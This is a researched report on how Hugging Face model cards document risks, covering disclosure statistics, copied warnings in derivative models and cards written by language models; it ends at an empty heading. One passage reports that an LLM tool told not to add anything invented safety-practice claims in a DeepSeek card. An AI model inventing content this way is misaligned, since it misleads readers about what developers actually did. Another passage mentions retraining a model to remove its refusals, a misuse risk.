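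The card for flan-t5-base, a language model from Google, warns that the model is "potentially vulnerable to generating equivalently inappropriate content" to what was in its training data. Readers learn that they may need some kind of filter, but not what sort of content to expect, which requests produce it or how often. They would have to test the model from scratch to find out, just as they would without the warning.

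The card for albert-base-v2, another language model, demonstrates gender bias with code that compares the model's predictions for male and female inputs. Readers can run the code to see the bias, try sentences from their own field, such as job applications, and repeat the comparison after further training to see whether the bias has gone. They can't tell from the examples how common the bias is, because the developer may have chosen striking ones.

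The third card, for martin-ha's toxic-comment-model, has a table of the model's performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues intended. An online forum's operator could see which groups the model does worst on and send comments about them to a human moderator, or pick a different model. Others could repeat the test to check whether the table is correct.

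A risk can be described specifically without being important. The catalogue includes the precise "biases toward anime female characters", while the vague sentence about flan-t5-base may cover far worse harms. Specificity does show how much the writer knew about the model. Someone had to run the model and look at what it did to write the second and third statements, whereas the first required only knowing that the training data contained unpleasant material.

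## Which developers disclose more, and which less?

On Hugging Face, large teams are more likely than small ones to document risks, and developers who upload many models are less likely to do so. Among the most popular models, the amount of safety language in a card depends on who made the model and hardly on how many people download it. Researchers have also reported that companies and the developers of higher-scoring models disclose less, but the evidence for both findings is weak.

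### Models with evaluation results

Chakraborti and colleagues found text on risks for only about 2% of usable models. To see what set those models apart, they used logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors raises or lowers the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. The outcome was whether a card had any text on risks or limitations after they removed placeholders.

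Their main sample was the 7,092 models with a known size and public training data, of which 7.9% (about 557) documented risks and 23% reported an evaluation. (The abstract gives 7,902 models, apparently with two digits swapped.)

The regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that a card documents risks, each x is a factor such as team size, and each b is a coefficient that the regression estimates. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. Because the left side is a logarithm, adding b to it multiplies the odds by e^b, where e is about 2.718. The coefficient for reporting an evaluation is 0.913, and e^0.913 is 2.49. The odds of documenting risks are therefore 2.49 times as high for a model with an evaluation, an increase of 149%.

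Chakraborti and colleagues describe models with an evaluation as "149.2% more likely" to document risks, but that figure is the increase in the odds, not the probability. If a model without an evaluation has a 6% chance of documenting risks, its odds are 0.06 / 0.94, or 0.064. Multiplying by 2.49 gives odds of 0.159, which correspond to a probability of about 14%, an increase of 129%. If the chance had started at 50%, the same coefficient would have raised it only to 71%. Risk text is rare enough on the hub that the mistake makes little difference here, and "slightly more than double" is a fair summary.

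Evaluation may be linked to risk documentation because developers who test a model learn where it fails and write that down. But the link with carbon emissions reporting is much stronger. Models whose cards report emissions have 8.8 times the odds of documenting risks. Calculating a training run's electricity use teaches a developer nothing about bias, so the most likely reason is that a minority of developers fill in the whole card. The same habit could explain much of the link with evaluation. The regression holds emissions reporting constant, but only 2% of the models had it, so this does little to separate thorough developers from the rest.

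### High scorers on a leaderboard

Of these models, 789 also appeared on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from May 2023 to June 2024. It ranked language models by their average score on six tests, mostly of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Chakraborti and colleagues ran another regression on these 789 models, using the average score instead of whether the developer reported an evaluation.

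The coefficient for accuracy is −0.763, so each increase of one standard deviation in accuracy multiplies the odds of documenting risks by e^−0.763, or 0.466, a 53% reduction. One standard deviation is roughly the distance from a middling model to one more accurate than five-sixths of its competitors. A model that starts at the group's average probability of 8.7% would fall to about 4.3%.

The paper's explanation is that competing for a high rank draws developers' attention away from safety. This is plausible, and the result also holds in a simpler version of the regression, but it rests on very few cards. Only about 69 of the 789 models documented any risks, and the regression estimates the effects of 24 variables, which leaves fewer than three such cards per variable. A common rule of thumb is at least ten, and the regression on 7,092 models has about 19. In the smaller regression, the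 coefficient for models trained on code is −16.6 and the coefficient for models covering several fields is +17.4, both with p-values of 0.99. Estimates this large with no statistical significance usually mean that a category contained too few cases to estimate an effect.

The 69 cards may also come from far fewer than 69 developers. The regression treats each model as a separate observation, so a developer who uploads ten versions of a model with the same card is counted ten times.

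Even if nobody cared about the ranking, high scorers might have less risk text because many of them are derivatives. Someone who fine-tunes a strong open-weight model starts with most of its score, and may feel that the original developer should describe its risks. The regression has no variable for whether a model is a derivative. The leaderboard models as a group documented risks slightly more often than the main sample did (8.7% against 7.9%), so taking part doesn't seem to discourage disclosure by itself.

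### Teams, companies and fields

The two regressions share most of their variables. In this table, a value above 1 means higher odds of documenting risks, and one below 1 means lower odds. "Not significant" means the result did not meet the 1% threshold that Chakraborti and colleagues set.

| Factor | 7,092 models | 789 leaderboard models |
|---|---|---|
| Card reports carbon emissions | 8.8 | 10.7 |
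| Card reports an evaluation | 2.5 | – |
| Accuracy one standard deviation higher | – | 0.47 |
| Team size one standard deviation larger | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Developer is a company | 0.81 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Developer is a non-profit | 1.7 (not significant) | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Medical training data | 0.29 (not significant) | 1.8 (not significant) |

Larger teams are more likely to write risk text in both samples. This fits Hugging Face's advice to divide the card among several people. Few uploaders can follow that advice, since individuals contributed about 88% of the usable models. Models with more commits (saved changes to their files) are also more likely to have risk text, while developers with many models are less likely to write any. On the leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of models a developer has published halves the odds of risk text.

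Leaderboard models from companies have 81% lower odds of documenting risks than those from another kind of developer with a team of the same size. But companies often have larger teams, which raises the odds. By these estimates, a company would be more likely than an individual to document risks if its team were more than about 1.6 standard deviations larger than the individual's. In the larger sample, the difference between companies and other developers is small enough to be due to chance.

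Both samples also leave out the companies readers are most likely to have heard of, because they include only models with public data and the developers of most well-known open-weight models keep their training data private. The result therefore applies to the unusual companies that publish their data and should not be extended to Google or Meta.

Models for sensitive fields such as medicine, law and finance are not significantly more or less likely to document risks than other models. This is disappointing, because a wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than a wrong answer about a film. In the larger sample, medical models appear to disclose less, but the difference is not significant. Chakraborti and colleagues identified fields from the labels on training datasets, so they may have missed medical models whose data had no such label. Audio models had significantly lower odds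 of documenting risks, by 61%. The audio category includes more than the voice generators that scammers use, so it is hard to know how much this shortfall matters.

### The 500 most downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, for which missing documentation is harder to excuse. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had what the paper calls safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

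The 75.2% is the least reliable of these figures, because the keyword search behind it is so broad. The search also distorts the comparison between risks. It matched 256 cards to the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and only 183 to the one for harmful bias, the reverse of the order that Rao and colleagues found when they extracted actual risks. The main reason is probably that Chae and colleagues put every word beginning with "capabilit" on the list for the first category, though popular models may also differ from the rest of the hub. Similarly, "synthetic" is on the list for obscene and abusive content, so the search counts a card that mentions training on synthetic data as addressing that risk.

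A long card full of general disclaimers can score higher on keyword counts than a short one with a careful test result. Chae and colleagues complain that developers often write that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested or how the model failed. The search is better at finding cards that don't discuss risk, because a card in English that contains none of these common words almost certainly has no such discussion. Of the 500 models, 124 matched nothing, including two without a card.

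A model's developer predicted the number of keywords in its card better than its popularity or technical characteristics did. Cards from Google and Meta tended to contain many keywords, while most cards for Qwen models contained few. Chae and colleagues also used software to convert each card into a list of numbers, with cards of similar meaning getting similar numbers. The cards of several large developers formed distinct groups. This grouping is weaker evidence about risk than the keyword counts, because a company's cards will resemble each other even if they share only a layout and a product name.

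If companies do write their cards to a house style, the 500 cards represent far fewer than 500 decisions. Qwen models alone made up 96 of the cards. If the Qwen team added a paragraph on risk to its cards, almost a fifth of the sample could change, and researchers who count cards would record one team's decision as a large improvement in developers' behaviour.

### Why popularity seemed to matter in 2022

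Chae and colleagues found that a model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01). In the October 2022 data from Liang and colleagues, however, 39.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models had a limitations section, compared with 17.4% of cards in general. Those 100 cards also averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for cards in general, and were three times as likely to report an evaluation.

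These findings are compatible, mainly because the studies compared different groups of models. Liang and colleagues compared the most popular models with the whole hub, including student exercises and abandoned experiments. Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular models, nearly all of which have cards and many of which come from established companies. A factor that predicts disclosure across the whole hub may not predict it within that smaller group.

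This can't be the whole explanation, because popularity mattered among popular models in 2022 too. Only 22.1% of the top 1,000 cards had a limitations section, which implies about 20% for those outside the top 100, or half the rate of the top 100. But even with that gap, R² would be very low. Knowing whether a card was in the top 100 would explain less than 2% of the variation in which of the 1,000 cards had a limitations section, since most cards in both groups had none. An R² below 0.01 therefore means that popularity isn't a useful predictor for an individual card, but the averages could still differ modestly.

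The extra text on popular cards was also less informative than its length suggests. Developers of popular models were more likely to include a limitations section, but they were also far more likely to use it to protect themselves with a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Among cards with a limitations section, Liang and colleagues found a disclaimer in 89.2% of those in the top 100 and 11.6% of those on the hub as a whole. About 30% of sections across the hub mentioned limitations of the training data and about 27% mentioned limitations of the model, and both shares were similar in the top 100.

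Better cards may also attract users. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately compared with 92 similar models that they left alone. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write, so most developers could produce one, at least if it is a general description that doesn't require new tests.

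### Restrictions that sit outside the card

A developer whose model card includes little about risk may have written about misuse elsewhere. Chae and colleagues compared the policies for five well-known model families. All five forbid causing harm, breaking the law and deceiving people, but they differ in what else they single out and in how easy they are to find from the model card.

| Model family | Where the restrictions are | Other subjects they single out |
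|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | In the licence | Failure to disclose; interaction with third-party tools |
| Gemma (Google) | In a separate policy that the cards mention | Sexually explicit content |
| DeepSeek | Attached to the company's own licence | Military use; personal data; discrimination |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | In a separate policy that the cards don't mention | High-risk uses; protection of minors |
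| Stable Diffusion | In the licence | Medical and legal uses; exploitation |

The count of 106 models with a policy excludes Qwen, because neither its cards nor its licences refer to Alibaba's published policy. Including all 96 Qwen models would raise the share from 21% to 40%, which is closer to the share of models whose developers have written down what they don't want people to do. The 21% figure is a better measure of what someone would learn from reading a card.

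These policies also make the apparent neglect of misuse look less serious for large developers. Misuse made up only about 4% of the risks in the 2024 cards, and hardly anyone mentioned fraud, but every one of these policies forbids deception. Some companies evidently address misuse in the licence and use the card to describe how the model works. However, forbidding a use doesn't show whether the model would be any good at it, which someone assessing the risk needs to know.

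### Recent open-weight releases

Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and agentic work, on 1 December 2026. The card's metadata names a licence that Amazon wrote for the model. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the terms are more generous than the name suggests but are not an open-source licence. Readers can tell from the name that special conditions may apply, but they have to open another file to find out whether any concern safety. In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) promotes Ergo mainly on its speed, cost and coding test results.

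The French company Mistral also wrote its own licence for Mistral Large 4, whose weights it released in October. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the main condition applies to businesses that sell access to hosted models. A company may therefore write a custom licence only to protect its revenue, rather than because it is worried about harm. The details KIberblick takes from the model card are technical: the model accepts text and images, works in every official EU language, can use software tools and has a setting for how much it reasons.

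Sources other than the card give better evidence of what Mistral thought about the risks. Before the release, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral advertises the model as "Trusted by Defenders" and highlights its skill at defensive security. Finding weaknesses in software is also useful to attackers, so the company had good reason to consult security experts before making the weights public. Mistral also got customer feedback during this period, so the three weeks were not purely a safety check.

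A "Limitations" heading can reveal little about whether a model card discusses harm. The card for Mistral Large 3, Mistral's previous flagship, lists as a limitation that the model's size makes it hard to run efficiently on limited hardware. This is useful to customers, and most surveys would count it as a limitation, but it concerns the buyer's costs, not whether the model could hurt anyone.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI opens its card for the Kimi K3 model (Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*) with links to a blog post, a full report and the licence, then describes the model's design and abilities. Someone comparing only the cards would miss whatever the report contains. The chip maker NVIDIA, which publishes its own cards for other companies' models, notes in its Kimi K3 card that the original doesn't disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them. Without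 that information, outsiders can't check the data for prejudices or private details that a model may pick up.

NVIDIA's practice of writing "Undisclosed" in a field is a small improvement on leaving the field out, because readers can see that someone considered the question and had no answer to publish. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to treat unknown risks in much the same way. NVIDIA is less helpful on risk itself. Its *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* says that building a model into a larger system "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data", boilerplate that would be equally true of any model on the hub.

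OpenAI's gpt-oss card, which reports a test of harmful retraining, is far more specific than any of these statements. But a developer can be specific without OpenAI's resources. The card for martin-ha's toxic-comment-model, a small fine-tune, includes a table of results by group that required only one set of tests.

Copies of models make it harder to attribute what a card discloses to a particular developer. Unsloth, which compresses other companies' models, published a quantised version of Mistral Large 4 with the name of Mistral's licence in its metadata. The card for a compressed copy of Mistral Large 3 gives almost the same launch command as the original card and adds instructions for running the model on software from Red Hat.

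An account called SinterForge went further and re-uploaded the whole of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, including its card. The card begins with a list of corrections, including a note that "we" removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) because it might confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour. "We" means Moonshot, which disclosed a fault where a search for risk headings would not find it. A researcher who counted cards by account would credit that disclosure to SinterForge.

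## Where does the risk text in a model card come from?

People who upload models to Hugging Face usually don't write the risk sections of their model cards themselves. About 96% of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues found in July 2024 were exact duplicates. The text can come from the default template, training software, or the card of the parent model (the model the upload derives from). Increasingly, it may also come from a language model. An uploader can publish any of this text without having thought about the risks.

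### Templates and training software

Many people train models with the *Trainer*, a program in Hugging Face's software library. According to the documentation, it can create "a draft of a model card" from the information it has. The uploader can supply the model's name, language, licence, tags, tasks, datasets and parent model, but none of these settings concerns risk. The program also has the model's test scores, but no information about who will use the model or what could go wrong.

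The card for *roberta*, a small language model on a Polish university's server, is one of these drafts. It gives the model's accuracy as 93.6% and its training data as "an unknown dataset", and the model description is a placeholder. A comment for the uploader, which is in the file but not visible on the web page, reads, "You should probably proofread and complete it, then remove this comment." If the comment is still in the file, the uploader probably never proofread the card.

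Templates can also supply warnings. One test card on Hugging Face has a notice under "Limitations and Biases" that "this section contains content that is disturbing, offensive", followed only by "More Information Needed".

An unfilled template can also make existing warnings harder to find. The card for *gemma pro 3.1b ko v0.1* has a placeholder even where the parent model's name should be, so readers can't easily look up what the original developer wrote about risk.

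### How cards change from parent to derivative

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as if they were families of living things. Laufer and colleagues downloaded each model's metadata and the full text of its card. When an uploader declares a parent, the metadata includes a tag with the parent's name and the type of derivative (fine-tune, adapter, quantised copy or merge). Laufer and colleagues built family trees by linking each model to its declared parent. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models in five generations. The method misses undeclared relationships and relies on the declarations being true.

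About 67% of the models had a card, as in other recent counts. Nearly all the models in family trees had one, partly because the trees are built from the parent models that uploaders declare in the metadata at the top of the card file.

On average, a derivative's card is about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. This implies around 10,000 characters for the parent and 5,000 for the derivative, both well above the average of 3,576 for all cards. A parent with a thousand derivatives counts a thousand times in this comparison, so the result mostly reflects derivatives of popular, well-documented models. The missing text could be about risk, but it could equally be benchmark tables or installation instructions.

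About 30% of derivatives have cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Hugging Face's default template uses the first phrase, and the Trainer's hidden comment uses the second. The 30% is a rough estimate of the share of cards written by software, because some uploaders delete the phrase and keep everything else, while others fill in the template and leave the phrase in.

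Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, but not in those of merges and quantised copies. They infer that the phrases come from fine-tuning software. They also found that fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, mainly in their metadata but also in the text of their cards. This supports their inference, because the reverse would be more likely if most people who fine-tuned a model had copied the parent's card.

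Restrictions on use can disappear too. Laufer and colleagues could compare a derivative's licence with its parent's in 320,065 cases, and the licence changed in 15% of them. They arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Most of the early licences, including those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, restrict use, while most of the later ones allow any use. But OpenRAIL, which restricts use, comes near the end, so the share of changes that removed restrictions may not be exactly 84%.

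Google's Gemma licence bans sexually explicit content and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. But uploaders who change this licence most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. Someone who reads only the derivative's card would conclude that Google's restrictions don't apply.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness could also produce this pattern. The Trainer keeps the parent's licence by default, so if the licence differs, a person or other software must have changed it. An uploader who always chooses MIT may never have read Google's restrictions, let alone decided they were unnecessary.

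### What happened to Meta's warning about Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 8B is a language model that supports eight languages and that many developers have adapted. Meta lists several uses as out of scope: illegal uses, uses that its policies forbid, and "Use in languages beyond those explicitly referenced as supported in this model card".

NVIDIA's *llama 3 1 8b instruct nemo* is a copy of the chat version in NVIDIA's own file format. Its card keeps Meta's list of languages and Meta's advice to check the security of any outside tools connected to the model. It also keeps Meta's statement that "this release introduces new capabilities", although that release was Meta's and NVIDIA only converted the file.

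An account called pek111 published a quantised copy on Hugging Face with a card of nearly 42,000 characters, about twelve times the average. Most of that text probably comes from Meta's card, since download instructions need only a fraction of the length. The instructions contain the name of another model, Llama 3 Typhoon, and an example file that seems to belong to a third. The owner evidently reused text from earlier uploads without checking it closely, so including Meta's warnings would not show that the owner had considered them.

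Cards for fine-tuned models tend to omit the original model's risk text. The Hugging Face card for one fine-tune of Llama 3.2 includes a training log that gives the loss (a measure of the model's errors) to five decimal places, but the template's fields for who developed, funded and shared the model are blank.

Derivatives of Gemma show the same contrast. A quantised copy of Gemma 3 reproduces Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card*, including the line naming Google DeepMind as the author, while the Korean fine-tune has only the unfilled template.

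This difference probably arises because people who compress a model have little to add to the existing card and tend to copy it, while people who fine-tune a model use software that drafts a new one. As a result, warnings are more likely to disappear when a model has changed a lot than when it has barely changed.

### When a copied warning is wrong

A copied warning can become false when further training changes the model. Meta notes that it trained Llama 3.1 on more languages than the eight it supports, and that developers may fine-tune the model for others. If someone fine-tuned it for Korean and kept Meta's card, users would still read that Korean was out of scope.

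Meta's wording creates another problem, because it defines unsupported languages by reference to "this model card". Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents, and often only English. If an uploader cut the list to English and kept the warning, the warning would rule out seven languages that Meta supports.

Reassurances copied from another model's card are more dangerous than copied warnings. Someone could retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, a risk OpenAI acknowledged for gpt-oss, and leave the original developer's safety results on the card. The card would then badly mislead readers about the retrained model, even though the results were true of the original.

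Many warnings copied from a parent model's card still apply to the modified model. A small fine-tune is unlikely to remove every prejudice the parent learned from billions of web pages, so a warning about biased training data will usually remain true. Quantisation changes a model less than fine-tuning usually does, so most of the warnings still apply, although exact test scores may not. Converting the file format should make no meaningful difference. The copied text on a quantised model's card may therefore describe the model's risks fairly well, but it doesn't show what the uploader thinks of them.

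The card for *base eval*, another upload on Hugging Face, includes Meta's example code, which loads Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A reader who ran that code to check a statement on the card would be testing Meta's model instead of the upload.

### Cards written by language models

A language model can answer every question in a template, including questions the developer would have skipped. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents CardGen, a program that does this. It answers 31 questions based on Hugging Face's guidelines, using the documented model's research paper and the README file from its code repository.

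For each question, CardGen uses a language model to split the question into smaller ones and pick the sections of the documents most likely to answer them. The model also writes a provisional answer from general knowledge. CardGen searches the chosen sections for passages that resemble this provisional answer, and a language model writes the final answer from those passages. For the question about bias and risks, CardGen instructs the model to act as a "practical ethicist", in place of the human expert that Hugging Face recommends.

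Human judges compared cards written by language models with the existing human-written cards for 50 models. Cards by Claude 3 Opus, the best language model, scored 7.28 for completeness against 1.92 for the human-written cards, and 6.56 for accuracy against 6.66. GPT-3.5's cards were also more complete than the human-written ones but much less accurate, at 4.51.

Risk was one of the harder subjects for CardGen. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score, out of 100, how well the retrieved passages supported the statements in each answer.

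| Language model | Summary of test results | Bias, risks and limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83 | 55 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64 | 32 |

All seven language models that the team tried did worse on risks than on test results. Research papers report results in detail but often contain little about harm, so the language model has to fill the gap with general knowledge. "The model may reproduce stereotypes" is true of most language models, but it is unsupported boilerplate if the documents contain nothing about stereotypes in the model being described. Papers also tend to exaggerate a model's strengths, and Liu and colleagues warn that a generated card may repeat the exaggeration.

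Newer language models make fewer mistakes than these, but they still have difficulty writing about risk. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,541 research papers on models and datasets, each matched with its code repository and Hugging Face page. To produce a reference card for each, one language model sorted passages by subject, three others wrote separate drafts, and an editor model checked the drafts against the sources and combined them. The team then asked ten language models to write cards from the papers alone.

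The best of the ten models left out about 21% of the fields in the reference cards. On average, the ten covered more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethical considerations. Also giving the best model the repository and Hugging Face page made almost no difference. The reference cards are an imperfect standard, since language models wrote them too. Two human experts scored a sample of 100, and their scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44).

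Zhang and colleagues compared the three drafts behind each reference card and found them unusually similar on ethical considerations. They attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence. With nothing in the sources to summarise, the models wrote similar placeholder text. Automatically written cards could therefore replace "More Information Needed" with smoother sentences that contain no more information.

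### How accurate is MCGenie?

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested a newer program, MCGenie. They removed the existing card from each model's repository and gave the remaining text files, along with any research paper, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They instructed it to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" when the files didn't contain an answer.

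Of the 48 cards Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, 26 (54%) had no factual errors, and the other 22 had between one and three incorrect sections out of 34. Because the sample is small, the true rate for similar models could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. Language models judged the cards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main judges of its own work. Toma and colleagues did not check their verdicts by hand, so the 54% is less reliable than a human count would be.

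About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the source it cited, such as the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims that the sources didn't support. Some mismatches arose because the developers' own files contradicted each other, which no automatic writer could have resolved without asking the developers.

A card can also be free of errors because it leaves the hard parts blank. MCGenie left the caveats blank in 12 of the 48 cards and the recommendations blank in 11, while the originals left each blank in three. It left out-of-scope uses blank in 16 cards, slightly fewer than the 19 originals that did so. A blank is preferable to an invented risk, but users would have lost some warnings if these cards had replaced the originals.

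The 48 models were also unusually well documented. Toma and colleagues chose popular base models whose cards had at least 1,000 words, and took at most one from each organisation. They found that a model's research paper improved the generated card more than any other type of file. Most hobbyists who fine-tune a model don't write a paper about it, so MCGenie would probably help least with the uploads whose cards are emptiest.

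A second program from the same team, MCTidy, is instructed to rearrange an existing card under standard headings without adding anything. The team did check this program's output by hand, and found that it had added or misinterpreted information under "Ethical Considerations" in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, it pasted in the template's description of what the section should contain. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it added broad claims about safety practices.

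Toma and colleagues regard most of the additions as vague, low-risk and easy to correct. That view is reasonable for readers who want a summary of the model, but not for those who want to know what DeepSeek did about safety. An invented safety practice could make a company look more careful than it was, and readers would have no reason to suspect it.

### Who is the author?

Generated risk text can still help users. A student who fine-tunes a model for a class may never have thought about how it performs in other dialects, and a language model could generate a note about this in seconds. A correct warning is equally useful to someone choosing between models, whoever wrote it. To find risks the developer missed, though, the program has to use sources beyond the developer's own documents, as a tool called RiskRAG is designed to do. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as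 drafts for people to check, which seems right given the errors so far.

Risk text becomes weaker evidence of what the developer believes when a language model can write it. When writing a warning took effort, a specific one suggested that somebody had thought about the problem. A developer can now generate a page of plausible warnings and never read them. A developer who reads the draft, removes what is wrong and keeps the rest does express a view, but the finished text may look exactly like one that nobody checked.

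People other than the developer were writing model cards long before language models began to write them. Liu and colleagues used 350 cards that Hugging Face's team had rewritten, because many of the other cards they collected were incomplete or barely altered copies. In *Add model card and metadata*, nielsr, a Hugging Face employee, offered to add a card to a research team's repository. The proposal covered metadata, the team's paper, a link to its code and a citation, but not risk. If the team accepted, the card would appear on its page, and readers could easily assume that the team had written it.

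The repository's history can sometimes show where the risk text came from, because Hugging Face records who made each change to a file. An owner who has revised a generated draft several times has probably read it. If the owner uploaded the card once and never edited it, they may have written it carefully elsewhere or pasted it in unread.

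## Why do developers leave risks out, and what does their silence show?

Developers leave risks out of model cards partly because risk sections take time and expertise to write, and partly because few users ask about risks and nothing else prompts developers to think about them. There is some evidence for each of these reasons, but almost none on whether developers stay silent because they fear lawsuits or losing users, or on how many aren't worried. On a hub where about 2% of cards name a risk, a missing warning is very little evidence that the developer saw no danger or is hiding one.

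### Time and difficulty

Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes a 2022 survey of eight people about reading and writing model cards. Two were machine learning engineers, and the others included a lawyer, a policy researcher and an executive assistant. They ranked the sections of a card by ease of writing, and agreed that the hardest were those on uses and on limitations and risks. They also ranked the sections in the order they would read them, but they mostly kept the survey's order, so the risk section's second place means little.

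Hugging Face's *Appendix* includes some of their comments. One respondent wrote that good cards "are time consuming to create". Another, asked what they disliked about model cards, answered "writing them lol bless you". Their answers fit Hugging Face's advice to have an expert on technology and society help write the risk section, but eight people are a very small sample, and most of them don't build models for a living.

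Hugging Face responded by making the section easier to fill in. Its staff collected passages on limitations and bias from existing cards, favouring wording that recurred on frequently downloaded models, and offered them to uploaders as ready-made text for each type of model. According to Hugging Face, this increased the number of cards. The ready-made text also let people who found risks hard to write about publish a warning without working out what the risks were.

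The time needed to write model cards matters most to people who upload many models. Liang's team spent about 40 minutes on each detailed card it wrote, which is little compared with training a large model. But someone with 50 small fine-tunes would need more than 30 hours to document them all. This may be one reason Chakraborti and colleagues found less text about risk from developers with many models.

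Developers also have to fit documentation around other work. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) rated 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions. The sample consisted of 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 28 documents from companies, 24 cards that developers had chosen to write on GitHub, and 30 other GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. Only 35% of the documents discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described what the developer had done about an ethical problem or gave any measurements.

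Only one of the Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias, so most of the 35% must have come from companies and from the GitHub developers who had adopted the format. Bhat and colleagues suggest that these writers had either a requirement to meet or a motivation of their own. If so, developers find the time when they have a reason to.

The paper attributes the gaps to teams sacrificing documentation for more pressing concerns, such as releasing a product quickly. That is plausible, but the ratings can't show it because they record what the documents contain, not why teams left things out. The evidence for this explanation comes from earlier research, including a study in which 45 practitioners from 28 organisations identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning to use.

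### Developers who don't think of the risk

Some developers have the relevant facts in front of them but don't think to write them down. Bhat and colleagues saw this in a laboratory experiment with 16 people who had trained and shared models before. Each person received an incomplete model card and a notebook, a file that combines code with written notes. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, then another 20 to build a new model from the same data and update the card.

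Eight of the 16 participants had DocML, a program that displays the standard sections of a model card beside the code. It explains each section, links to good examples and points out empty sections before the user exports the card. The other eight knew about model cards from a survey before the experiment but worked without DocML.

Three of the eight people who used DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the other participants did. The three additions were simple. Two noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third listed the sensitive information it used and discussed how it might affect two groups of people. Everyone had the same dataset, so the people who left ethics out had this information too. They spent much of their time looking for the code that matched each section of the card, and wrote mostly about how the model worked and how they had trained and tested it.

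The result is suggestive but weak. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would end up in the DocML group. A technical fault also left one of the three without access to the program until the end of the second task.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, heard something similar from developers. The team, which also built the AI Model Risk Catalog, held 40-minute sessions with 16 AI developers to design a better risk report, and revised the design after every few sessions. Each developer brought the card of a model they had recently used. They then looked at a draft report on BERT, a popular language model, and decided whether they would use the model in a chatbot that filters job applications.

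The developers said they usually concentrated on the technical parts of a card and often overlooked the risk sections. They also said they felt "enlightened and inspired" by the risks the researchers showed them. This supports the idea that many developers recognise risks only when someone points them out. However, the paper doesn't report how many felt this way, and people in an interview may be polite about the interviewer's work. The developers were also judging other people's models, so the sessions don't show whether they would have missed the same risks in their own.

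### How RiskRAG suggests risks

RiskRAG is a program that drafts a risk report for a model using what other people have written about similar ones. It works in several steps:

1. It compares the model's description with 2,672 model cards that have distinct risk text and with 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database.
2. It takes the risk text from the most similar cards and incidents, and a language model rewrites it as short phrases such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions".
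3. It generates four likely uses of the model and matches the risks to them.
4. It takes advice on reducing the risks from similar cards and attaches it to the risks it fits.
5. It ranks the risks, putting those that affect more uses or have already caused real harm nearer the top.

Rao and colleagues tested the first two steps on 215 popular models whose cards already named risks. They gave RiskRAG only each model's description and compared its suggestions with the risks the developer had listed. Using the ten most similar cards for each model, RiskRAG found 75% of the listed risks. An uploader could therefore have found most of these risks by reading the cards of about ten similar models. The 75% figure, however, depends on a fairly loose automatic test of whether two phrases mean the same thing.

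Only 20% of the risks RiskRAG suggested were in the developers' own cards. Some of the rest were repeats or didn't apply, but the team read the suggestions for the ten most downloaded models and found that most were relevant and missing from the cards. The card for Google's flan-t5-large, for example, covered biased training data and inappropriate output. RiskRAG added false statements, malicious use and poor performance in unsupported languages. Even a popular model's card with a filled-in risk section can therefore leave out risks that the developers could easily have found.

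The suggestions still need checking. For one model, RiskRAG listed the creation of misleading images as a risk, although that model could only take images as input and produce text.

### What readers did with a fuller list of risks

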